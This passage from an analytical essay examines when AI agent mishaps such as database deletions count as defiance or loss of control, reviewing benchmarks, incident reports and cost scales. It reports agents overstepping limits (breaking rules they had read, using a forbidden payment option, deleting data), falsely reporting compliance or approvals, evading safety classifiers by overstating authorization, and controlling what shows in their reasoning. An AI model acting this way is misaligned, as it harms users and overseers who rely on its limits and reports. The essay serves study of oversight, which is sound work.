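| Rules missing | 0 of 300 | 165 of 300 (55%) |

Pressure mattered much less than the missing rules. Among runs where the rules were missing and a forbidden tool was available, pressure raised the violation rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, though it slightly lowered the rate for one model, MiniMax M2.7.

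The remaining 600 runs, described earlier, all included pressure and a forbidden tool. In 250 runs on ten new tasks, the rules were missing and the violation rate was 62%. In another 250, the rules were restored and there were no violations. The last 100 used summaries that kept the rules and also had no violations, compared with a rate of 87% when summaries dropped the rules.

Losing the rule affected some models more than others. In the ten-task round, the rate ranged from 30% for Tencent's hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax M2.7. In one task, hy4-preview and DeepSeek V4 Flash both received a summary that had lost the instruction to leave accounts alone and wait for the policy lead. Hy4-preview asked the policy lead for approval, while DeepSeek V4 Flash suspended five accounts. A cautious model therefore gives some protection even when the rule is gone.

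In one of the six original tasks, which closely resembles Yue's, an agent sorts a mailbox and must wait for confirmation before deleting anything. The published totals imply that agents deleted messages in 31 of 50 runs when the rule was missing and in none of 50 when it was visible. That makes Yue's explanation plausible. With the rule missing, agents destroyed data permanently less often, purging a recovery snapshot in 12 of 50 runs and records in 7 of 25.

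### The 28 runs with the rule in view

The 9.33% figure is the most interesting one for defiance because these agents broke rules that were still in their input. Ying and colleagues don't explain the figure, but their other tables show where it comes from.

All 28 violations with the rule visible occurred in one of the six tasks, artifact recovery. The published rates for that task work out to 18 violations by GPT-5.6-luna, 20 by DeepSeek V4 Flash and 20 by MiniMax M2.7. No violations occurred without the forbidden tool, and each model ran the task only ten times with the tool available and the rule missing. At least 8, 10 and 10 of the violations must therefore have occurred with the rule visible, and these add up to 28.

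The models broke visible rules about 9% of the time overall, but three of them broke one particular rule almost every time, and the other two never broke it.

In that task, the agent had to recover a missing file using only resources that belonged to a project called forge-lab, and report that it was blocked if the documented checks failed. The violation was to fetch the file from an outside registry. Most of the other rules that the team quotes name the forbidden action, such as publishing a release or deleting messages. This one describes what is allowed, so the agent has to infer that the registry is forbidden. Some of the 28 agents may have been mistaken, failing to see that the rule applied, and others may have been defiant after running out of permitted options. Two models followed the rule every time, so it can't have been too unclear to follow. The models' reasoning might show which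 agents were mistaken and which were defiant, but the paper doesn't reproduce it for these runs.

Restoring the rules brought violations down to 0% on ten tasks, but artifact recovery wasn't one of them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that agents usually obey a rule they can see, but not the team's stronger claim that restoring the rules eliminates the problem.

### What simulated tools leave out

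The agents in this experiment chose from a short list of tools, and the forbidden one had an obviously dangerous name like "execute_production_rollback". An agent with a real command line can run almost anything, and a dangerous command may have a harmless-sounding name like "migrate diff". The simulation therefore leaves little room for an agent to run a destructive command by mistake, as the one that wiped the Supabase database did. It also can't show whether an agent would look for a login with more permissions, because the simulation had none.

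Models may behave differently when a task looks like a test. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in its evaluations of GPT-6 Astra. Even with no violations in 250 runs, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. At that rate, an agent that had one such opportunity a day would break the rule about five times a year.

### Still in the history, but without effect

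A rule can remain in the model's input without influencing what the agent does. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied this with 103 simulated tasks involving things such as files, email and money. A user set a task with a safety rule. After dozens of harmless exchanges about other things, the user asked the agent to resume the task, repeating the rule in only some runs.

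After a long history, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the task in a way that broke the rule in 12.4% of runs when the rule appeared only in that history, and in 1.0% when the user repeated it. After a short history, the rate was 1.0% either way. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens (word fragments), which fits easily into a modern context window, so the rule was still in the model's context. All seven models in the study showed the effect, and it was largest in the small Qwen3.5-4B.

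These agents fall between one that forgets an instruction and one that defies it. They could see the rule but seem not to have connected it with the task they were resuming, so the fourth condition probably isn't met. Plan Mode may have the same weakness. In *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, Cursor's staff told Carlos that such edits were a known issue and recommended starting a new chat, because the restriction works more reliably at the start of a session.

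Yue's agent could also belong here. If compaction kept her instruction in the summary, a huge volume of email could still have stopped it from affecting what the agent did.

### How often agents break rules they have read

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that agents sometimes defy rules. It placed 12 openly available models in seven simulated organizations with staff, documents and chat, and gave them tasks that nobody could complete without breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures but have only one, with nobody available to add the other. An obedient agent would leave the task unfinished and report back. In one version the user stated the rule, and in another the rule was in an internal document that the task referred to.

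Agents broke rules stated by the user in 4.7% of runs and rules written in documents in 32.2%. When the instructions pressed the agent to finish, with up to six automatic reminders, the rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. Rules against destroying data showed the largest gap between the two versions. Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

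In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared in the agent's input before the agent first used a work tool. Another model reviewed a sample of 98 such violations and judged that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. The agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule.

In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that lacked a signature. It tried to sign in somebody else's name, but the software blocked the attempt. After two reminders it considered a special payment option, wrote that the documents reserved it for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, and used it anyway. This run meets all five conditions about as clearly as a log can show. When the user stated the same rule, the same model withheld the payment through all six reminders.

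So rules did influence these agents, but they gave the person who assigned the task more weight than the organization that person worked for, like an employee who disobeys the company to please a manager. Lee and colleagues also chose situations where obeying meant failing the task, so their percentages don't apply to ordinary work, where an agent can usually finish without breaking anything. They didn't test commercial models such as Claude or GPT-6.

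Older commercial models did badly on a test that was harder than obeying one prohibition. It measured whether they complied with procedures drawn from regulations while simulated people pressured them. GPT-5 completed 98.2% of its tasks but had a compliance rate of only 35.2%, according to *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both report improvement in their newer models. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious flags for misaligned behavior with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic office settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, and describes that model as less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints.

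It is hard to work out from such summaries how often agents defy instructions. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic model, the company counts an action as "reckless" whether it ignores an explicit constraint or a common-sense one. A measure of recklessness would then include agents that were never given the relevant instruction as well as those that disobeyed it. The figures also come from the companies that sell the models, though Anthropic reports unflattering results alongside the good ones.

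### What could establish defiance

To show that an agent defied an instruction, an investigator first needs the exact text the model received immediately before the harmful command. A transcript of what the user typed isn't enough, because compaction may have removed part of it or the harness may not have delivered a message yet. Nobody has published this record for Replit, OpenClaw or the Cursor complaint, though it would settle in minutes whether the first two conditions were met.

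The reasoning the model wrote before acting is the best evidence for the next two. If it names the rule and the production table and then proposes to delete the table, there is little doubt about either. Reasoning that doesn't mention the rule is weaker evidence, since a model may recognize a rule without writing it down. Written reasoning may also become less reliable as models improve. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI also emphasizes the need for ways to examine models beyond reading their reasoning.

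An investigator with a copy of the environment can also rerun the agent from the moment before the deletion, with and without a reminder of the rule, as the comparison by Shen and colleagues suggests. If the agent deletes the table when the rule is far back in its history but stops when somebody repeats it, the agent probably overlooked the rule. If it deletes the table even after the reminder, defiance is more likely. The test isn't perfect, because repeating a rule also signals to the model that the rule is important. The investigator would also need many reruns, since the same model can act differently on the same input.

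Developers can sometimes study a model's internal activity for evidence of whether the agent recognized what it was doing, without relying on the model's own account. Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5 still occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that the company's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. But an action can be transgressive without breaking an explicit instruction, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis because they don't have access to the model's internals.

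### Why an apology isn't a confession

Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that it made its admissions when questioned and spoke of a "catastrophic failure on my part". The PocketOS agent also confessed when Crane asked for an explanation. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* quotes it as saying "I decided to do it on my own", when it should have asked first. Both agents' statements read like those of someone who knew the rules and broke them.

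The model wrote its apology after the mistake, from an input that contained the damage, an upset user's question and usually the instruction. All four of the shop's agents could produce the same apology under those conditions. Even the forgetful agent can correctly write that it violated an explicit instruction once the developer points out the instruction and the missing table. The apology shows that a violation occurred, but not whether the instruction was in the agent's input when it acted.

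OpenClaw may be a real example. According to Particle.news, screenshots show the agent acknowledging that it had violated Yue's instructions and apologizing. Yue believed that compaction had removed the instruction before the deletions began. If she was right, the agent admitted to violating an instruction that was no longer in its context when it acted.

Investigators can check part of an agent's confession against a log. A model with its recent commands in its input can often list them accurately, and the PocketOS agent's description of its command agrees with what Railway found. One reader, commenting under a copy of Crane's post on a FreeBSD forum, therefore went too far in writing that an agent's confession means no more than one from a tarot deck. But nobody can check what an agent says about its motives, such as panic. It may write "panicked" because people write that in apologies,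 and models learn to write from text by people.

Statements about actions can be false too, even when the agent makes them straight away. Lee and colleagues sorted the final reports after 178 violations, all from tasks in which the agent had broken the rule only under pressure to finish:

| What the agent reported | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed to have complied | 60 | 34% |
| Described the action but not as a violation | 49 | 28% |
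| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 | 24% |
| Disclosed the violation plainly | 24 | 13% |
| Left it out | 2 | 1% |

Models that broke more rules also tended to disclose fewer of their violations. If agents describe their own recent actions this unreliably, their accounts of why they acted deserve even less trust. In Anthropic's interviews with Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, the model's most common concern is that its self-reports may not be valid, because it may give positive answers only as a result of training. An agent's apology could equally be a result of training.

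An agent's confession can still help an investigator find the right command or file, but it isn't enough on its own to reclassify a case from "forgetful" or "mistaken" to "defiant".

### False reports as a criterion of their own

People supervise agents largely by reading the agents' reports. A user who reads that all the tests pass will move on to the next job, and one who reads that the backups are gone may stop looking for them. After the deletion, Replit's agent falsely reported that Lemkin's data was unrecoverable. He believed this for a while, which could have made the loss permanent.

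False reports and defiance can each occur without the other. Replit attributed its agent's statement about the rollback to hallucination, so the agent misled its user without defying anything, at least on this point. Qwen 3.8 27B broke rules in ten of the runs that Lee and colleagues examined but never falsely claimed to have complied. People can still respond when an agent breaks a rule and admits it, so false reports need their own criterion. An agent meets it if it told its user something untrue about its actions or the state of the system that could have changed what the user did next.

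This wording leaves out intent, which is as hard to establish here as it is for defiance. A false report misleads a user who acts on it, whether the model was deceptive or mistaken. Intent matters more to a developer deciding how to retrain the model.

The worst cases combine disobedience with false reporting. In one of the simulated organizations, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, which sent a notification to 6,412 email subscribers. Its final report described the update as a draft still awaiting approval. In another, Muse Glimmer 30B falsely recorded that a chief financial officer had approved a regulatory filing by email, and the regulator's website accepted the filing. Neither agent destroyed any data, but a supervisor who relied on their reports would have had no reason to intervene. This makes both cases closer to a loss of control than one in which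 an agent deletes a table and reports it.

A false report may also be a sign that the agent recognized the rule, because an agent that doesn't know an action is forbidden has no reason to misreport it. In the ten-task round by Ying and colleagues, agents that could no longer see the rules broke them in 155 runs, but at most 11 of those runs included a false status report. Agents in Unfinished-Bench, most of which had read the rule, falsely claimed compliance about a third of the time. The two teams measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

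An agent can also give a false report to software. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. All were aimed at finishing the user's task, and they made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single reply from the model, and one task can involve hundreds, so the share of tasks affected could be higher. Anthropic also found the model less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

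How much a false report matters depends on whether people have another way to find out what happened. People soon notice an empty database, and a log kept by the harness doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. The developer whose Supabase database was wiped didn't need either. Antipov reports that, minutes after the deletion, the agent stopped work, told the developer that the database was destroyed, and took the blame.

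## How much damage: scale as a criterion

The Supabase agent's honesty didn't undo the deletion, and many people judge such events mainly by the size of the loss. Wiping a personal web project seems too small to count as a loss of control, but a deletion that cost a billion dollars might seem to count regardless of what the agent knew.

### People, hours, data and money

No single measure of scale captures both how many people an event affects and how badly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets out the computer failures that banks and other financial firms must report as major, uses several measures with separate limits. They include:

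- more than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports critical functions
- an impact on data that harms the firm's business
- damage to the firm's reputation, for which media coverage is enough
- costs of more than €100,000

An accident is major if it affects a critical service and exceeds at least two of the limits.

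If PocketOS were a bank and lost three months of customer records for three days, it would have to report the accident based on the duration and data loss alone, before anyone had worked out the cost. Under these rules, the type of system can matter more than the amount of data. Lemkin's database was probably missing for more than a day too, and the press covered it heavily, but it's hard to see what critical service depended on it.

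The number of files or records affected is a poor measure of damage. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code destroyed that many of a developer's files. Recovery might take an hour with a recent backup, or months without one. Counts can also mislead for cyberattacks. The 2023 attack on the file transfer service MoveIT exposed the data of around 64 million people, yet its effect on the UK economy was close to negligible, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks*. That assessment came from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a nonprofit set up by the UK insurance industry, which ranks such events in five categories.

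### Which costs count

The damage from a lost database and a grounded airline can be compared in money, but only if people agree on which costs to count. The European Commission counts replacement software and hardware, staff time, compensation to customers, lost revenue, and legal and technical advice. It excludes routine maintenance and improvements made after the incident. Under these rules, the support plan Grigorev bought to get his data back sooner would probably count, but the extra nightly copy he set up afterwards would not.

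The rules cover only the costs of the firm that had the incident. In the PocketOS case, much of the damage fell on the rental firms, and some on travelers whose bookings had vanished. The Cyber Monitoring Centre does include effects on other organizations, but it leaves out legal liability, fines and harm to individuals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*. So the total for PocketOS depends heavily on whose losses count.

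The size of a loss also depends on when it is measured. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trades wiped roughly $1 trillion off US share prices within minutes, and the stocks then recovered. The loss measured at the lowest point was far larger than the loss at the end of the day. PocketOS's loss also shrank once Railway found the missing data, but the work it had already caused its customers over the weekend still counts as damage.

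Small firms rarely publish a total for their losses. Fortune reported that Delta Air Lines' chief executive said the 2024 CrowdStrike outage had cost the airline $500 million, and Delta and CrowdStrike later disputed who was to blame. Delta had shareholders to inform and a large claim to support. A small firm often has neither, and much of its loss is the owner's own time, which no invoice records. Ed Lewis, a founder of the Cyber Monitoring Centre, also points to "victim stigma", meaning that firms keep quiet because they fear bad publicity or lawsuits. The OECD's entry on PocketOS classifies the harm as economic and reputational but gives no sum. Large companies can keep quiet too, and Amazon doesn't appear to have put a figure on the Kiro interruption.

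### The $1.4 billion threshold

Apollo Research's study needed a single number for each scenario, and used economic damage. Stix and colleagues converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

*score* = 100 × log₁₀(*dollars*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The log₁₀ of a number is the exponent to which 10 is raised to get that number, so log₁₀ of 100,000 is 5. The denominator is about 14.74. A loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, the study's level for human extinction, scores 100.

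| Loss | log₁₀ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5 | 34 |
| $1 million | 6 | 41 |
| $100 million | 8 | 54 |
| $1.4 billion | 9.15 | 62 |

The last row is the upper limit of what the team calls a deviation, the mildest of its three degrees. The figure comes from *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), in which the Department of Homeland Security listed events that could test the preparedness of the whole United States. The threshold for inclusion was $100 million in direct losses for an earthquake or flood, and $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted the $1 billion for inflation.

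The borrowed figure doesn't fit accidents very well. *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a later working draft, explains that the frequency estimates for attacks on data covered only deliberate acts, not accidents or equipment malfunctions. They would therefore have left out an agent's honest mistake, however much damage it did. The drafters also couldn't obtain defensible estimates of the damage such attacks do.

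The department had also declined to combine different kinds of harm into one number the way Apollo's scale does. It examined six kinds, including deaths, psychological distress and environmental damage, and considered combining them infeasible. It put no dollar value on a death. A cyberattack on physical infrastructure qualified if it killed one person or cost $100 million. On Apollo's scale, an accident that killed one person and did $1 million of damage would score only 41, unless someone first assigned a dollar value to the death.

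Stix and colleagues accept that money may not be the perfect measure and suggest that others could try health or wellbeing ratings. They defend the threshold as a "principled boundary" because it excludes events with limited harm and easy containment, though they don't regard any of their boundaries as exact. But the least expensive of their 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold, so a limit of $5 billion or $20 billion would have divided the scenarios in the same way.

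### Where the known mishaps fall

The estimates below are rough guesses that assume $100 for an hour of skilled work and $10,000 for a month of an editor's time. The last case comes from Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, which describes an agent with access to a production server wiping a finished season.

| Event | Assumed costs | Total | Score |
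|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | 10 to 50 hours of recovery work; no lost sales, because the courses are free | $1,000 to $5,000 | 20 to 25 |
| Replit, July 2025 | 10 hours of recovery work, or at most the 100 hours Lemkin had spent on the app | $1,000 to $10,000 | 20 to 27 |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Low: 25 rental firms lose $1,000 each, and PocketOS $25,000. High: 200 firms lose $4,000 each, and PocketOS $200,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | 32 to 41 |
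| TV season, October 2026 | Low: 5 editors redo 3 months of work. High: 20 editors redo 6 months | $150,000 to $1.2 million | 35 to 41 |

The number of rental firms is an assumption. *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports the loss in months of customer data, which can't be converted into dollars without the number of customers. The TV estimate leaves out the cost of a missed broadcast, which could exceed the cost of the editing.

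The guesses can be rough, because a tenfold error moves a score by less than 7 points. Even if the high estimate for PocketOS were 100 times too low, the event would score 54, still below the threshold.

The scale is misleading for the same reason it is forgiving. The damage threshold for a national-level event is 1,400 times the high estimate for PocketOS, but their scores are 62 and 41, which makes PocketOS look about two-thirds as serious. Damage of about $23 million scores 50, which looks like half of human extinction. The scale suits a graph that has to show both a $30 billion scenario and the end of humanity, but dollar figures are clearer for comparing deleted databases.

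### Two expensive failures without an AI agent

If enough damage could turn an ordinary mishap into loss of control, there should be examples among large software failures. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures are a useful test because neither involved an AI agent.

Knight Capital was a US trading firm whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The software still contained a function that Knight no longer used and had accidentally broken in 2005. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August certain orders triggered the broken function, which couldn't detect when an order had been filled. According to the SEC (2013), the US markets regulator, the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and traded more than 397 million shares.

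The SEC found that Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in some stocks and about $3.15 billion of bets against others. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that orders kept going out while technicians looked for the fault, and that nothing automatically stopped them when the firm exceeded its own capital limits.

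CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on other companies' computers. On 19 July 2024 it distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, 2024). The outage lasted for days, grounded planes and closed businesses (Gorelick, 2024). The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, directly lost $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft (*CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500*). About a quarter of these companies had disruptions, and they lost an average of $43.6 million each (Axios, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). Parametrix's chief executive told Reuters that worldwide losses could reach $15 billion, Neowin reported.

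On Apollo's scale, Knight's loss scores 59 and CrowdStrike's scores 66 for the Fortune 500 alone, or 69 worldwide. Only CrowdStrike's exceeds the national threshold. But Knight's case looks more like a loss of control in the everyday sense, because for 45 minutes its staff watched a system do something they didn't want and failed to stop it. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers, which then needed repair, but nobody had to stop it from doing anything new. If Knight's software had been trading very cheap shares and lost only $4,600, its staff would have had just as much trouble stopping it.

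The Knight case also shows a weakness in how Apollo measured persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate as for severity, arguing that harm which lasts longer usually costs more. That is plausible for blackouts and recessions, but Knight lost more in 45 minutes than most firms could lose in a year. An agent that copied itself onto a rented server to avoid a shutdown and ran up a $200 bill there would score 16 for both severity and persistence, even if nobody could find it to switch it off.

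A defender of the claim could reply that neither failure can count because loss of control requires an AI system. Suppose, then, that an AI agent had released the CrowdStrike update by mistake, reported it honestly and stopped when an engineer told it to. At $15 billion, this would be by far the most expensive of the agent accidents described here, and governments would be right to investigate it. But the cost would only measure how important the accident was, and the engineers could still direct the agent. Damage alone would establish loss of control only if it killed everyone, because nobody would be left to control anything.

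Even as a measure of importance, a dollar total can mislead because it doesn't reflect the size of the victim. Delta's reported loss also scores 59, but Knight's pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which covers cloud companies among others, accounts for size by treating a direct loss as significant above €500,000 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower.

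### A threshold as a filter

Thresholds are still useful. Nobody can investigate every deleted table, and a minimum amount of damage is a simple way to set trivial cases aside. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* suggests a similar use in insurance, where a policy could exclude cyber incidents above a certain category, which would be clearer to customers than pages of legal language. Dollar limits in prediction markets can serve the same purpose. Investigators can then use a threshold to choose which cases to examine and a separate test to decide whether those cases count as loss of control.

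It is difficult to decide where to set the threshold. A threshold of $1.4 billion would exclude Knight Capital and every mishap in the table, so people looking for early warnings would have no cases to study. Stix and colleagues themselves write that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events. The EU's €100,000 limit for financial firms is more than 10,000 times lower and might be just low enough to include PocketOS.

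A filter based only on money also discards some cases that few people would call trivial. The EU's rules for cloud companies treat any incident that causes a death as significant, whatever it costs. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a laboratory that tests blood for London hospitals, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre gave the attack a middling rating. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the centre's technical committee, still called it one of the most impactful recent attacks on the UK, because it affected people "beyond its mere financial impact". For coding agents, a filter that combined hours of disruption, the number of people affected and any injuries would be more practical than a dollar limit alone, because victims usually publish the first two but rarely the cost.

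### Adding up many small losses

The CrowdStrike outage's $15 billion in damage comes to about $1,800 for each of the 8.5 million machines affected, which is within the range assumed for Replit. People treat the outage as one huge event rather than millions of small ones because a single faulty update caused all of it.

An AI model could cause losses in a similar way. Suppose that a popular model tends to use any database address it finds in an old settings file without checking it, and that this costs 5,000 firms $20,000 each. Each firm's loss scores 29, but their combined loss of $100 million scores 54. With 70,000 firms, the total would reach the national threshold, although each firm would still have lost only $20,000.

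Both sets of EU rules already count small incidents as one if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and are large enough in total. But a company applies this only to its own incidents, so no one would add up the losses of 5,000 separate firms. The version for financial firms also exempts the smallest businesses.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre combines losses across companies. In 2025 it treated attacks on the British retailers M&S and Co-op as a single event because one attacker claimed both, they happened close together and the methods were similar, according to Retail Systems' *M&S and Co-op cyber attacks deemed Category 2 Systemic Event*. It called the event "narrow and deep" because two companies and their partners bore most of the damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* contrasts this with the CrowdStrike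 outage, in which many firms each lost far less. A shared flaw in a model would probably cause a pattern of losses more like CrowdStrike's, but spread over months.

That difference in timing is one reason for caution. The Department of Homeland Security included only events with a distinct beginning and end, so it left out continuing problems such as car accidents. Deletions by agents may be more like car accidents than like an outage. With enough users, even a very reliable model will cause a large total loss, just as a safe car model will be in many crashes if millions of people drive it.

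The cause is also harder to establish. CrowdStrike's update crashed each machine in much the same way, whereas an agent's deletion depends on its instructions, its permissions and what it finds. Agents running Claude models deleted data at PocketOS and in the Supabase project, but the first used a token it had found and the second misunderstood a Prisma option. Because the causes differed, the combined loss would be weak evidence about either model.

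Investigators can reasonably add losses together when they can show that the same specific flaw caused them, for example by giving the same model version the same kind of settings file and watching it repeat the mistake. The developer can then use the total to judge how much a fix is worth. The total would also justify a report to regulators, even if no single victim would have had to make one. But 70,000 agents that all stop when their users tell them to are still under control, even if their mistakes have cost $1.4 billion.

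## Lost data and lost control: irreversibility as a criterion

A company can earn back lost money but can't recover records once every copy is gone. Whether the damage is permanent may therefore seem a better sign of lost control than how much it costs, since being in control suggests being able to put things right.

But irreversible damage, such as the loss of data with no surviving copy, is different from irrecoverable control, where people can no longer stop or redirect the AI system. In the invented online shop, either could happen without the other:

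| | Staff can stop the agent | Staff can't stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **They can undo the damage** | It deletes the orders table, and they restore it from a backup | It keeps changing prices from machines they can't find, and they correct the prices every night |
| **They can't undo the damage** | It deletes the only copy of the orders table, then stops at once | It keeps deleting records that have no copy, from machines they can't find |

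If the agent deletes the only copy of the orders and stops, the shop has lost them for good, but the staff still decide what the agent does next. The agent that keeps changing prices has destroyed nothing, but it is more worrying because the staff can't prevent it from moving on to something worse.

### Which dominoes are still falling

How persistent a deletion is depends on whether people can stop the agent and any deletion already under way. A backup doesn't make the deletion less persistent. In the domino comparison by Stix and colleagues, it only helps people stand the fallen dominoes up again.

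An agent may be easy to stop even when a deletion it started is not. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes a case in which Claude Code ran a deletion script in the background for about four minutes. The agent noticed that something was wrong and tried to kill the script, but the deletion continued. The blog suggests that safety guardrails had shielded the script. If so, other software on the computer kept the agent from ending the harm it had started.

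The damage in that case was permanent. When a file is deleted, the computer normally signals to a solid-state drive which space is free, and the drive can then erase that space. According to the blog, this happened within the four minutes. Recovery tools could still list the file names but returned only zeros where the data had been.

The domino comparison is harder to apply when missing data keeps causing harm. After the PocketOS deletion, travelers kept arriving to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. Restoring the bookings would have repaired the damage and prevented more of it. Stix and colleagues refer to the "immediate harmful process" that the AI system starts, which suggests that they would count the nine-second deletion but not the weekend that followed. Even if the whole weekend counts, the harm continued because data was missing, long after the agent had stopped.

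### The Swedish television season

The television season in the cost estimates above may not be an example of an agent's mistake, because the broadcaster now denies that AI was involved.

In October 2026, unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, where it supposedly deleted the entire finished second season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeats the sources' estimate that many hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it didn't know of any AI involvement. The same day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the AI claims as disputed.

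TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an "AI agent that acted independently" was responsible and blamed the "human factor". Landymore pointed out in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026) that this did not rule out AI. Grigorev's deletion, for example, also involved a human factor, because he let the agent run the command. But by 19 October, TV4 had investigated and found human error with no AI involved, according to Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026). C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* also reports the denial.

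A named executive and an investigation are better evidence than unnamed sources, so an agent probably didn't delete the season. Some doubt remains, because TV4 was Mastiff's customer and neither company seems to have published the server's logs. No instruction to an agent has become public either, and the only information about permissions is the sources' claim that Mastiff gave an agent access to the server.

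TV4 says the backup failed but the raw footage survives, so Mastiff has to edit the season again. The premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

Whether this is irreversible damage depends on what counts as lost. The finished edit is gone, but editors can make another from the same footage, at considerable expense. Programmers can likewise rewrite code, and PocketOS's customers could reconstruct some bookings from emails, but nobody can retake wedding photos. "No surviving copy" therefore covers both losses that people can repair with enough work and losses that nobody can.

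The season is a useful test even if no agent touched it. Within five days, the leading explanation changed from a rogue agent to a human mistake, but the edit was still lost. Permanence alone can't make a deletion a loss of control over AI, because a person's mistake can be just as permanent.

### The 48,218 files

In the September 2026 report about Claude Code, the agent's role is not in dispute, but the evidence comes from one developer's Reddit post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post is no longer online.

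The developer was repairing software that analyzes historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent had orders to copy the files it needed, test its fixes on the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. Ten repair jobs went well, and the eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy the agent used for testing.

Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account of what followed:

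1. The agent found that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old mirror.
2. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. Here they led to the live project.
3. The script left the junctions themselves alone but went through them and deleted the files on the other side.
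4. In 103 seconds it logged 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were files in the old mirror, which the agent meant to delete. The developer believes that the other 48,218 were live project files.

The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. By that time the script had finished.

If this account is right, the agent broke an instruction by mistake, because it didn't recognize that the instruction applied. Its permissions evidently covered both the mirror and the live files. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files a command can reach, but Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an added Linux system. The instruction to leave the live files alone may have been their only protection.

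None of these accounts mentions a recovery. The script also damaged the folder where Git keeps the project's local history, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. An older copy may exist, which would make the permanent loss smaller than the headline figure. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale of the loss.

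By the developer's account, much of the damage is probably irreversible, but the developer never lost control of the agent. The script ended, and the agent reported what it had done and waited for the developer.

### The same command at two firms

Suppose two firms give the same agent the same task and permissions, and at both firms it runs the same command, which deletes the orders table. One firm restores the table from a backup within hours, while the other has no backup and loses its old orders permanently. If a mistake counts as a loss of control only when the damage is irreversible, then only the second firm has lost control of its agent, even though the agent did the same thing at both.

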